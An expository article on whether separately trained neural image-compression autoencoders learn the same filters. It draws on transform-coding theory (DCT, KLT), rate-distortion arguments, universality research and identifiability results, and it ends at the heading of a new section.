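# Do independently trained image compression autoencoders learn the same operations?

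## What is an image compression autoencoder, and when do two of them share an operation?

An image compression autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short code for storage or transmission, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the image. For decades engineers designed both steps by hand, as they did for the 1992 JPEG format, which is still one of the most common. Researchers now train neural networks on photographs to do both steps. In January 2025 the JPEG committee sent a learned compression system, JPEG AI, for publication and reported a gain of nearly 30% over the most advanced solutions (JPEG, 2025). The committee describes JPEG AI as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning.

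Training starts from random numbers, and nobody specifies which patterns the networks should respond to. A second run from different random numbers could therefore produce the same inner workings as the first, or different ones that compress just as well. Telling which happened requires clear definitions of "inner workings" and "the same", because two networks can match in one respect and differ in another.

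### Why a codec transforms pixels before storing them

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other. *Data-independent Low-complexity KLT Approximations for Image and Video Coding* (2021) gives 0.95 as the widely adopted figure for the correlation between adjacent pixels, and the measurements behind *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* (2026) range from about 0.9 to 0.98. A codec that stored every pixel separately would therefore store much of the same information repeatedly.

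In theory, the best remedy is to look up each whole block of pixels in a codebook of typical blocks. But the codebook and the work of searching it grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (Ballé, Chou and colleagues, 2020, *Nonlinear Transform Coding*). Transform coding is the practical substitute. The codec expresses the block as weights on a set of patterns, rounds each weight separately, and stores the results.

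Two pixels are enough to see the gain. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of two neighbours, measured from mid-grey, and let the codec store

$$s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

in their place. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ preserves squared length, so a rounding error in $s$ or $d$ becomes an error of the same size in the pixels. If each pixel has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation is 0.95, then $s$ has variance $1.95\sigma^2$ and $d$ only $0.05\sigma^2$. Nearly everything that varies is now in one number, and the other stays close to zero.

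That saves space, even though there are still two numbers to store, because more probable values take fewer bits. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022) explains that under a good lossless code, an outcome of probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits. A fair coin flip takes one bit, while a flip that almost always lands heads takes almost none on average, as does a weight that almost always rounds to zero. For Gaussian pixels and fine rounding, the pair $(s,d)$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-0.95^2} \approx 1.7$ fewer bits than $(a,b)$ at the same error.

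The discrete cosine transform (DCT) extends the same idea to larger blocks, using waves as its patterns. For a row of eight pixels, pattern number $k$ gives pixel $n$ a weight proportional to $\cos(\pi(2n+1)k/16)$, where $k$ and $n$ run from 0 to 7. Pattern 0 is flat, pattern 1 fades once from bright to dark, and pattern 7 changes sign at every pixel. Multiplying a horizontal wave by a vertical one gives the 64 patterns that JPEG uses for blocks of 8×8 pixels. According to *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), the aim is to encode how structures of different scales change across the image rather than the colour intensity at each pixel. For photographs, these waves are also close to the patterns of the Karhunen-Loève transform (KLT), which are the principal components of the image data.

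Yang and colleagues write the core of JPEG as a single line:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{round}(D A C x), \qquad \hat{x} = C^{-1} A^{\top} D^{-1} \hat{z}.$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $C$ converts each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value and two colour values. $A$ applies the DCT to every block, and $D$ scales each weight, which determines how coarsely it is rounded. The decoder runs these steps in reverse. The encoder may also shrink the colour channels, and it finishes with lossless coding of the integers. Without the shrinking, each block of 64 values becomes 64 integers, so all the savings come from rounding and from the fact that zeros take few bits to store.

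### The learned codec

A learned codec keeps this scheme and replaces the matrices with neural networks. The running example here is usually called the factorized-prior codec, from *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2016). Most neural codecs still follow the same plan, according to the survey *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026).

The encoder has three stages. Each stage slides a bank of small filters over its input, keeps every second or fourth result in each direction, and then applies a nonlinear step called generalized divisive normalization (GDN). GDN divides each response by a measure of the combined strength of all the responses at the same spot, so the responses to a faint edge and a strong edge differ less than they would in a linear system. In the greyscale version, the first stage has 128 filters of 9×9 pixels and keeps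 every fourth result. The other two stages apply 5×5 filters across all 128 channels and keep every second result.

The encoder outputs a stack of 128 maps, called latent channels, each one sixteenth as high and as wide as the image. A 256×256 image has 65,536 pixels and its code has 32,768 numbers, only half as many. As in JPEG, most of the saving comes later. The codec rounds every number to the nearest integer, and an entropy model, which is a learned probability distribution, determines how many bits each integer takes. In this codec, the entropy model is "factorized", meaning that each latent channel has its own distribution and each number is treated as independent of all the others. *Joint Autoregressive and Hierarchical Priors for Learned Image Compression* (2018) describes it as a fixed entropy model that the encoder and decoder share. Later designs relaxed this. *Variational image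 compression with a scale hyperprior* (Ballé, Minnen and colleagues, 2018) added a small second code that captures spatial dependencies left in the first, so that the distribution adapts to each image.

The decoder mirrors the encoder, with upsampling in place of downsampling and an approximate inverse of GDN. Its weights are separate from the encoder's. Training adjusts encoder, decoder and entropy model together to minimise

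$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(\hat{y})\right]}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2\right]}_{\text{squared error}},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the rounded code and $\hat{x}$ the restored image. Lambda works as an exchange rate: spending one more bit pays off when it lowers the squared error by more than $1/\lambda$. A large lambda gives better images and longer codes. Nothing in the loss mentions edges, waves or colours, so whatever filters emerge do so because they lower this sum for the training images, within what the architecture allows.

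The output of rounding stays constant almost everywhere as the input changes, so its derivative there is zero and gradient descent gets no signal through it. Ballé and colleagues therefore add random noise between −½ and ½ during training, which imitates the rounding error, and round only when they use the finished codec. They trained on 6,507 photographs from ImageNet, a large image database, and repeated the training from scratch for every value of lambda, so this one codec is a collection of separately trained networks.

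Bits per pixel (bpp) measures the size of the code, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the quality of the restored image. PSNR in decibels is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error and 255 is the largest pixel value. In one heavily compressed example of 752×376 pixels, JPEG used 4,283 bytes (0.121 bpp) and reached 24.85 dB on brightness, while the learned codec used 3,986 bytes (0.113 bpp) and reached 27.01 dB. The 2.16 dB difference means the learned codec had about 39% less squared error. JPEG 2000, a later hand-designed format, came closer, with 26.61 dB at 0.113 bpp.

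### What counts as an operation

Anyone can print out the 64 patterns of JPEG and see what it does. For a learned codec, "operation" could refer to several things.

An operation can be an encoder filter, which is the pattern of pixel weights the encoder uses to compute one number of the code. It can also be a decoder basis function, which is the image pattern the decoder produces from one number of the code. In JPEG the two are the same apart from scaling, because the inverse of the DCT matrix is its transpose. In a learned codec they can differ. For example, a codec for pixel pairs might store a single number, which its decoder copies into both pixels, so its basis function is two equal pixel values. Its encoder might store the average of the two pixels or only the left one. These two encoders have different filters but work with the same decoder, so a match between two decoders is weak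 evidence that their encoders match.

Either pattern is harder to read off in a nonlinear network, because GDN changes the effective filter with the content of the image. In *Opening the Black Box of Learned Image Coders*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2022) set every number in the code to zero except one, ran the decoder, and defined the resulting picture as that channel's basis function. This recovers the exact pattern in a linear codec, but in a learned one it gives the pattern that appears when all the other numbers are zero, which may differ from what the same number contributes when a real photograph is decoded.

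An operation can also be a step that no single filter performs, such as separating brightness from colour. Two codecs could both do this without having any filter in common. JPEG does it explicitly, through the matrix $C$. A learned codec does it if some channels carry only brightness and others only colour. Duan and colleagues decoded one trained codec channel by channel. The channel with the highest bit rate held the picture's brightness, the next held its colour, and the two after that responded to vertical and horizontal edges.

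### Universal across what?

In this literature, universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features or operations. To make the claim precise, we have to specify what is allowed to vary.

*Discovering shared interpretable operations in image compression autoencoders* (Mazini Rodrigues, Keriven and Maugey, 2026) tests whether a single network applies the same operations to different images. A linear codec always does. The DCT, for example, applies the same 64 patterns to every photograph. A codec with randomly drawn patterns would also apply the same patterns to every image, but two such codecs, drawn separately, would have nothing in common. Sharing across images and sharing across networks are logically independent, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other.

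In *Autoencoder based image compression*, Dumas, Roumy and Guillemot (2018) asked whether each compression level needs its own network. They trained seven autoencoders, each with a different lambda (the trade-off between rate and error), then took a single autoencoder and only coarsened its rounding, by factors of up to ten. The single autoencoder compressed as well as the seven and saved four days of computing per network. One set of patterns can therefore serve a wide range of rates. The experiment did not test whether seven separate training runs find the same set.

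One way to train two autoencoders independently is to change only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data. This is the cleanest test of independent training, because the runs differ only by chance. But it is a narrow test, since both runs share every design choice, and some of those choices may affect the filters. For instance, Ballé and colleagues represented the filters inside their network by DCT coefficients during training. If two runs of that network learned similar waves, this representation could be part of the cause.

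Two autoencoders can differ in architecture, such as in the number of channels, the nonlinearity or the entropy model. A match between them would be more impressive than one between autoencoders with the same architecture, but some kinds of match become impossible. For example, a codec with 128 channels and one with 192 cannot have the same weights, and their filters cannot all be matched one to one.

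Lastly, the training data can vary. Nearly all these codecs learn from photographs, which have strong statistical regularities, including the 0.95 correlation. If codecs trained on different photographs share filters, those regularities are the obvious explanation. If a codec trained on medical scans or screenshots of text also learned the same filters, the architecture or the loss would be the more likely cause.

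### The same at which level?

The other half of a universality claim is what should match. We can again distinguish the possibilities using two pixels, $a$ and $b$, with their scaled sum $s$ and difference $d$. In each row below, the two codecs match at the level named on the left but not at the level in the next row. We ignore rounding for now.

| Level of the match | What it requires | Two codecs that match here but not at the next level |
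|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | The same restored image for every input | One stores $s$ and restores both pixels from it; the other also stores $d$, but its decoder ignores it |
| Information in the code | Each code can be computed from the other | One stores $s$ and $d$; the other stores the length and angle of the arrow from $(0,0)$ to $(a,b)$ |
| Subspace | An invertible linear map carries one code to the other, so the filters span the same patterns | One stores $s$ and $d$; the other stores $a$ and $b$ |
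| Individual filters | The same filters, up to order and sign | One stores $s$, then $d$; the other stores $-d$, then $s$ |
| Weights | The same parameters in the same places | (no further level) |

The third row matters most for codecs. One codec stores $s$ and $d$, blending and comparing its pixels, while the other stores $a$ and $b$, handling each pixel alone. A 45-degree rotation and a change of sign turn one code into the other, even though the operations look different, and without rounding both codecs restore the image perfectly. A researcher who fits a linear map between the two codes will therefore correctly find a perfect match, while one who compares the filters one by one will correctly find none.

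With rounding, the codec that stores $a$ and $b$ uses about 1.7 bits more per pair than the other codec when the correlation is 0.95. A loss that includes the number of bits can therefore distinguish the two codes. Reconstruction error alone cannot, and it is all that an ordinary autoencoder is trained on. This is one reason to check results from other autoencoders before applying them to compression autoencoders.

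The rate term does not remove all the freedom, though. In *Exploiting Latent Properties to Optimize Neural Codecs*, Balcilar, Damodaran and colleagues (2025) prove that if a codec works best with uneven rounding intervals, another codec can achieve the same rate and distortion with plain rounding to integers. The new encoder is the old one followed by an invertible function $f$, and the new decoder is the old one preceded by the inverse of $f$. The function changes each number in the code separately, so it stretches and squeezes the scale of a channel without mixing channels. This difference is mild, but a measure that compares raw code values would still detect it.

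Ballé and colleagues noted a related freedom in 2020. The decoder receives only integers, so its behaviour between them does not affect any image. Two decoders could therefore restore every image identically and still have quite different slopes at those integers. Any method that interprets a decoder through its derivatives has to account for this, since it could show a difference that has no effect on the images.

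Similar statistics are a weaker form of agreement than any in the table. In 2018, Dumas and colleagues found that the values in all but one of their autoencoder's 128 channels followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and symmetric tails. The DCT coefficients of the video standard H.265 have much the same distribution. But when the researchers decoded single numbers to see which patterns the channels represented, they concluded that the learned code had "nothing to do with these DCT coefficients".

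### Strong and weak universality

Even when we compare individual filters, the claim that two autoencoders learn the same operations has a strong and a weak version. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation) arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles exist, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

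Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of a finite group. The simplest case of this task is addition on a clock face. For addition modulo 113, earlier work had found that a network turns each number into cosines and sines at a few frequencies, then adds the numbers using trigonometric identities. Chughtai and colleagues generalised this algorithm to any finite group and found that networks of different architectures consistently learned it. However, which members of the family a network used, and how many, changed from seed to seed. In the clock-face task, these members are the frequencies. They took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

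For codecs, strong universality would mean that every run learns the same fixed list of filters, including, say, a vertical edge filter of a particular width. Weak universality would mean that every run learns oriented, wave-like filters at several scales, but the particular orientations and scales depend on the run. The weak claim is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because "oriented and wave-like" describes the DCT, many kinds of wavelet and much of what any image model learns in its first layer. The weak claim is worth testing only if the family of filters is defined narrowly enough that a trained codec could fall outside it.

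The claim comes from research on image classifiers. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one classifier from different random starting points. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers paired units across networks by correlation. Some units had near-perfect matches in the other network, but for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. Groups of units often spanned the same subspace with different individual directions, as in the third row of the table. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, then made universality one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They wrote that if the claim held in its strongest form, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They had seen detectors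 for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of classifier, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

More recent work has made the question more precise but has not answered it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) observes that a component's position within a layer of a language model is arbitrary, so it is initially unclear what "the same circuit" in two models means. Latent channels pose the same problem, since there is no reason to expect channel 17 of one codec to correspond to channel 17 of another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that one can change the basis of an intermediate result, adjust the functions around it to compensate, and get a different circuit that is equally faithful to the same network. A difference between two models may therefore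 reflect only how someone chose to describe them.

The question matters in practice because an explanation of one trained network may not hold for another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares GPT-2 small, an early language model, with five models of the same design that were trained identically to one another except for the seed. All six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate at working out which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. GPT-2 small needs three of its attention heads (components that move information between words) for the task, while each of the other five needs two, so an analyst who had studied only GPT-2 small would have got the number wrong for the rest. The agreement among the five suggests that the difference comes more from the training recipe than from chance. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system,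 finds circuits that vary from one trained copy to the next, and recommends that any claim about such a circuit specify the trained solution for which it holds.

The network that Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues studied performs 73,600 multiply-and-add operations per pixel, while a DCT on 16×16 blocks needs 210. If filters extracted from a trained codec could replace part of the network, compression might take much less computation. One codec using the same filters on every image would be enough for this. Sharing between separately trained codecs matters when deciding whether to build such filters into a standard or into hardware, because without it the next training run might produce a different set that works just as well.

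## Does theory predict that separately trained autoencoders agree?

For linear networks, theory gives an exact answer. A linear autoencoder trained only to restore its input can learn almost any filters. Training it to minimize the number of bits as well determines the filters except for their order and sign, provided that the data are Gaussian and no two patterns have the same variance. Photographs are not Gaussian, and some of their patterns have nearly equal variance. Real codecs are also nonlinear, so the predictions for them are weaker.

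### Squared error alone leaves the filters open

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $B$ with $p$ rows, which gives $p$ numbers. The decoder multiplies those by a matrix $A$ with $p$ columns. The rows of $B$ are the filters, and the columns of $A$ are the basis functions. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $ABx$.

Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that if the covariance matrix of the data has full rank and distinct eigenvalues, a single product $AB$ minimizes this network's error. That product projects each image onto the subspace spanned by the first $p$ principal components. They also showed that every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, so there are no poor local minima. Two fully trained runs should therefore reconstruct every image identically.

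Their filters can still differ, because for any invertible matrix $C$ of size $p \times p$,

$$AB = (AC)(C^{-1}B).$$

The second encoder mixes the code using $C$ and the second decoder undoes the mixing, so the restored image is unchanged. For a code of 16 numbers, $C$ has 256 free entries. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to produce a rather "random" looking $C$. They thought this was why earlier simulations had spread the work evenly over the hidden units, which hid the connection with principal components.

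Two such networks are only guaranteed to learn the same subspace. For autoencoders trained without a rate term, successful stitching (joining one network's encoder to another's decoder through a fitted map) is therefore weak evidence that their filters match. Some training choices limit how the filters can differ within that subspace. *Principal Bit Analysis* (Bhadane, Wagner and Acharya, 2021) cites earlier work in which a penalty on squared weights limited the differences to rotations and reflections. But a rotation can still turn two clean filters into two blends.

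### What changes when bits count

An ordinary autoencoder has a limit on how many numbers it stores, and a number that varies widely uses up no more of that limit than one that hardly varies. In a codec, the widely varying number takes more bits. If a Gaussian number has variance $v$ and the codec rounds it in small steps of width $\Delta$, it takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\, v/\Delta^2)$ bits. With a separate distribution for each of $n$ numbers, the total is

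$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n) + \text{constant}.$$

Encoders that only rotate the axes leave the rounding error in the image and the determinant of the covariance matrix unchanged. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the variances is at least as large as this determinant, with equality only when the numbers in the code are uncorrelated. The rotation that needs the fewest bits is therefore the one that decorrelates the code. If the resulting variances all differ, the only axes that do this are the principal components, so the rotation is the KLT, unique except for the order and signs of its patterns.

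For the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, the KLT is the scaled sum and difference. If each pixel has variance 1, the product of the two coefficients' variances is 0.0975, which gives the saving of about 1.7 bits per pair, or 0.84 bit per coefficient. If a second training run ended with its axes turned by an angle $\theta$ from these, its coefficients would have variances $1 \pm 0.95\cos 2\theta$.

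| Turn of the axes | Variances | Extra bits per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the KLT) | 1.95 and 0.05 | 0 |
| 1° | 1.949 and 0.051 | 0.004 |
| 5° | 1.936 and 0.064 | 0.09 |
| 10° | 1.893 and 0.107 | 0.26 |
| 45° (raw pixels) | 1 and 1 | 0.84 |

Rotating the transform ten degrees away from the KLT loses almost a third of the KLT's savings, so gradient descent has a clear signal to correct it. Correcting the last degree saves only 0.004 bit. We should therefore expect two runs to learn very similar but not identical filters.

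Bhadane and colleagues proved the general result for all linear encoders, not just rotations. It holds for every cost that is "strictly Schur-concave" in the variances, which means roughly that the cost falls whenever the variances become more unequal while their sum stays the same. A cost that only counts the numbers in the code does not have this property, which explains the freedom Baldi and Hornik found. Even a slight curvature in the cost removes that freedom. Bhadane and colleagues then showed that the training loss of a linear codec with a factorized entropy model has this curvature when the data are Gaussian. If the eigenvalues are distinct, every filter in an optimal encoder is a principal component.

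*High-Rate Transform Coding* (2000) also gives two simple proofs that the KLT is optimal for Gaussian data without assuming a high rate, so the result does not depend on high image quality. In the linear case, lambda affects how strongly the encoder scales each filter and how many filters it uses, but not their directions. Linear codecs trained at different compression levels should therefore share their filters, though the higher-quality ones should use some extra filters. This fits the earlier finding by Dumas and colleagues that one autoencoder could replace seven.

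The result depends on the entropy model. Suppose a codec stores the raw pixel $a$, then stores $b$ using a distribution centred on $0.95a$. The remaining variance of $b$ is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so with fine rounding the pair takes the same number of bits as under the KLT. The rate term therefore no longer favours sums and differences over raw pixels. Many later codecs have entropy models that predict each number partly from numbers already decoded. Theory thus predicts the closest agreement between factorized-prior codecs, and allows more variation as the entropy model captures more of the dependencies between the stored numbers.

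### When turning the axes costs nothing

Now take any two uncorrelated patterns with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. After a turn by $\theta$, the product of the variances is

$$v_1 v_2 + \frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{4}\sin^2 2\theta.$$

If the variances are equal, the second term is zero, and every angle takes the same number of bits. This is why the theorem requires distinct eigenvalues.

Horizontal and vertical detail come close to such a tie, since photographs vary by similar amounts in both directions. Consider a block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below them. Let the correlation be 0.95 between adjacent pixels and $0.95^2$ between opposite corners. The KLT of this block has four patterns: the average, with variance 3.80; the left-right difference and the up-down difference, both with variance 0.0975; and a checkerboard, with variance 0.0025. Turning the two tied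 patterns by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{a-d}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which compare opposite corners. These are also uncorrelated, and each again has variance 0.0975.

One seed could therefore produce a horizontal and a vertical filter, and another seed two diagonal ones, with the same error and number of bits. If we compared the filters one at a time, the best match would have a correlation of 0.71, even though the planes that the two pairs span would match perfectly.

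Separately trained autoencoders can disagree even when the two variances are only nearly equal. If one variance is 10% larger than the other, rotating by a full 45 degrees adds about 0.0008 bit per coefficient, a thousandth of the penalty for storing raw pixels. The noise from training on random batches can easily hide a difference that small.

For non-Gaussian data, however, two patterns with equal variance can take different numbers of bits, because their distributions can have different shapes. A distribution with a sharp peak at zero generally takes fewer bits. When variances tie, the data have more than one KLT, and Effros, Feng and Zeger (2004) proved in *Suboptimality of the Karhunen-Loève transform for transform coding* that the worst can perform arbitrarily worse than the best. Earlier work had found a gap of 1.5 dB. If straight differences have a sharper peak than diagonal ones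 in photographs, they could take fewer bits, and all seeds might agree after all.

### Why photographs favour waves, and why they also favour edges

The KLT depends only on the data's covariance matrix, and different collections of photographs have similar covariance matrices. The statistics of photographs are roughly stationary, meaning the correlation between two pixels depends on how far apart they are and not on where they are in the picture.

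If the pixels are arranged in a ring, stationarity means that multiplying a pattern by the covariance matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. This changes the height of a wave but not its frequency or position. Waves are therefore principal components whatever the correlations are, and the correlations only set their variances. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal variance, which is another tie, so a wave of that frequency is a principal component at any position along the ring.

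Unlike a ring, a real block has two ends, which fix the position of the patterns. For three pixels in a row, with correlations of 0.95 between neighbours and $0.95^2$ between the outer two, the KLT patterns are proportional to $(1, 1.02, 1)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -1.97, 1)$. The DCT patterns are proportional to $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$. A convolutional codec slides its filters across the image without block boundaries, so its patterns may keep some freedom in position.

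Finding the same waves in two codecs would not show that either had learned anything about edges. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8×8 patches from natural scenes. They got components that looked the same from noise that matched the scenes' strength at each frequency but had random phases, and so contained no edges.

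Their companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), explains why. A sharp edge consists of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Correlations between pairs of pixels capture the strength of each frequency but not this alignment. Olshausen and Field took an image of squiggly lines and generated new images from its statistics. The lines disappeared when they used only the joint distributions of pixel pairs up to eight pixels apart, but the local line structure remained when they used the joint distribution of whole 3×3 blocks.

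They then looked for a code that exploits this structure. Their method represented a patch as a weighted sum of basis functions and minimised the squared error plus a penalty that favours a few large weights over many moderate ones. One version penalised the absolute value of each weight. The number of bits needed to code a value also grows linearly with its absolute value under a Laplace distribution, which Dumas and colleagues found in nearly all of their codec's channels.

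Olshausen and Field trained 192 randomly initialised basis functions on 16×16 patches from ten landscape photographs. Most of the functions became short, oriented edge patterns, each covering a narrow band of frequencies. Training lowered the entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 bits to 4.0 bits. A loss that includes a bit count can therefore favour localised edge filters over waves that fill the patch.

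Together, the learned functions covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. But if the statistics of photographs don't change under a small shift, a shifted set of edge filters should do equally well, apart from effects at the patch borders. The objective therefore determines the family of filters better than it determines the individual filters, which corresponds to weak universality.

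Effros and colleagues proved that even the best KLT is suboptimal for some non-Gaussian sources. But Jana and Moulin (2006), in *Optimality of KLT for High-Rate Transform Coding of Gaussian Vector-Scale Mixtures*, proved that the KLT remains optimal at high rates for a broad class of non-Gaussian sources, roughly those in which random factors rescale Gaussian values. If photographs were non-Gaussian only because contrast varies from place to place, wave filters might remain the best choice. The aligned phases of edges are a different kind of departure from the Gaussian, and they give localised filters their advantage.

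### What nonlinear networks add

Ballé and colleagues (2020) trained codecs on points in a plane drawn from a banana-shaped density. The best linear transform they found had axes that were not perpendicular, so it was not the KLT. The nonlinear codec could bend its axes to follow the banana, and it performed almost as well as a codebook optimised directly for the same data. In the dense parts of the banana, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were nearly perpendicular, as were those of the encoder's inverse Jacobian, so the codec behaved like a KLT whose axes change from place to place.

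A geometric argument explains the right angles. At high quality, the inputs that round to the same code fill a small cell whose edges are the columns of the encoder's inverse Jacobian. Among cells of this kind with equal volume, a cube has the smallest average squared distance from its centre, so perpendicular edges reduce squared error. Rotating the cube doesn't change this distance, so the direction of the axes must come from the entropy model, which works best when the numbers in the code are independent.

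At realistic bit rates, these two pressures can conflict, and the cells may stop being cubes. Ballé and colleagues concluded that the character of the transform changes with the bit rate. In the linear Gaussian case, by contrast, the axes are the same at every lambda. Ballé and colleagues also extended the argument to measures of image quality other than squared error. For these, the right angles appear only after a change of coordinates that depends on the measure, so two codecs trained for different measures may have different local axes. Duan and colleagues proposed that learned codecs in general compute a nonlinear counterpart of the KLT, but left the proof to future work.

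There is a more formal result for variational autoencoders. In these networks, the encoder gives a mean and a noise level for each number in the code, and the loss penalises codes that differ from a standard Gaussian. In 2016, Ballé and colleagues pointed out that the training loss of their codec resembles that of a variational autoencoder.

Rotating the code does not change the idealised loss of a variational autoencoder, yet the individual numbers in trained codes often line up with meaningful properties of the image. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this alignment to the practical shortcut of adding independent noise to each number. The penalty then acts as a fixed limit on the total precision shared among the numbers.

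They illustrated this with a decoder that turns two numbers into three:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y).$$

Noise in $x$ contributes to the squared error with weight 50 and noise in $y$ with weight 3, so $x$ should get most of the precision. With the best division of the budget, the error is 24.5 in the units of the example. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to compensate, the noise-free output stays the same, but the weights become 30.5 and 22.5. Neither number is then unimportant enough to save precision on, so the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

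Rolínek and colleagues proved that, under a simplified version of the loss, the decoder's Jacobian has perpendicular columns at every optimum. As in the linear case, these columns identify unique axes only if the Jacobian's singular values are distinct.

The researchers measured how far each trained decoder was from this alignment, with 0 meaning perfect alignment. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, variational autoencoders scored 1.08, or 0.76 with a heavier penalty. Ordinary autoencoders scored 1.62 and random decoders 1.86. When the researchers allowed the noise in different numbers to be correlated, the score rose to 1.73, which supports their explanation. But the alignment was far from complete. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, variational autoencoders scored 1.59 and random decoders 2.11.

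The theorem does not carry over directly to codecs, because a variational autoencoder can set the noise level for each number and each image, while the noise in a codec always lies between −½ and ½. The codec's encoder instead controls precision by scaling a number up or down. The factorized entropy model is the main thing that breaks the symmetry.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) compared individual code numbers across runs for another kind of autoencoder, which multiplies the outputs of two linear filters. A single matrix describes each number in such a code, so the overlap between two runs can be calculated exactly. The best one-to-one pairing of numbers captured about 0.8 of the total similarity for codes in which many numbers are active at once, and 0.65 for sparse codes. The overall structure was very similar across runs. These networks can still represent the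 functions that result from rotating and combining their code numbers, so we would expect runs to agree more closely on the overall structure than on individual numbers.

### What identifiability theorems guarantee

A more general theory concerns when data determine a code. It assumes that hidden variables generated the data through an unknown function, and the question is whether a learned code must recover those variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery only up to some class of transformations.

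*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) sorts these classes by strength. The strongest guarantee allows only reordering and rescaling, so a learned code for three variables might contain $2Z_3$, $-Z_1$ and $0.5Z_2$. A weaker guarantee allows an invertible function of each variable, such as its cube. A still weaker one allows linear mixing. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* also describes recovery in blocks, where the code identifies groups of variables but may mix the variables within a group.

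If two codecs recovered the same variables up to order and scale, their variables would differ from each other only in order and scale. If the guarantee allowed mixing, only the subspaces would have to match.

Mixing is still possible when the decoder is nonlinear. According to *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025), any two codes that reproduce the same data distribution through a certain class of polynomial decoders are related by an invertible linear map plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the same freedom that Baldi and Hornik found in linear networks.

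Proving a stronger result requires stronger assumptions. For example, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that the latent variables can be recovered up to their order and an invertible function of each one. Its proof relies on a penalty that makes the estimated Jacobian sparse, so that each variable affects few outputs. The usual codec loss has no such penalty.

There are other gaps between these theorems and trained codecs. Nobody has a list of the hidden variables behind photographs. A codec is designed to discard information, and how much it discards depends on lambda. The theorems describe models that fit the data distribution perfectly, but a real codec is trained on a limited set of images for a limited time. For image codecs, recovery in blocks is probably the most realistic of these guarantees, because ties such as the one between horizontal and vertical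 differences determine a pair of patterns as a group but not the individual patterns in it.

### Which operations should recur

For colour images, the same theory can predict agreement on one operation and freedom in another. Suppose that red, green and blue each have variance 1 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.9. If weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the equally weighted sum, which is brightness, has variance 2.8, and every combination whose weights add up to zero has variance 0.1. Because brightness has 28 times the variance, every run should separate it from colour. Any two perpendicular axes within the colour plane would work equally well, so one run might contrast red with green while another splits the plane differently. In real photographs the three correlations are not exactly equal, which may favour particular axes.

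| Operation | Prediction for separate runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local average brightness | Shared | Its variance is far larger than that of any other pattern |
| Separating brightness from colour | Shared | The colour channels are strongly correlated |
| The two colour axes | May differ | Their variances are similar |
| The subspace of coarse patterns | Shared at similar bit rates | Most of the variance of photographs is at low frequencies |
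| Horizontal and vertical filters, or diagonal ones | May differ, unless edges break the tie | Their variances are nearly equal |
| Exact position and orientation of each fine edge filter | May differ | A slightly shifted family should compress about equally well |
| Order and sign of the channels | Free to differ | Neither affects the error or, with a flexible entropy model, the number of bits |

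These predictions are most certain for the same codec trained from two seeds with a factorized entropy model. They should also hold fairly well when the training photographs change, because most photographs have similar covariances. They are less certain across different entropy models, bit rates or measures of quality, because each of these can change which axes are best. They should hold less well for screenshots of text than for new photographs, because screenshots have different covariances and many more sharp edges.

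## How can a nonlinear autoencoder be read as a set of filters?

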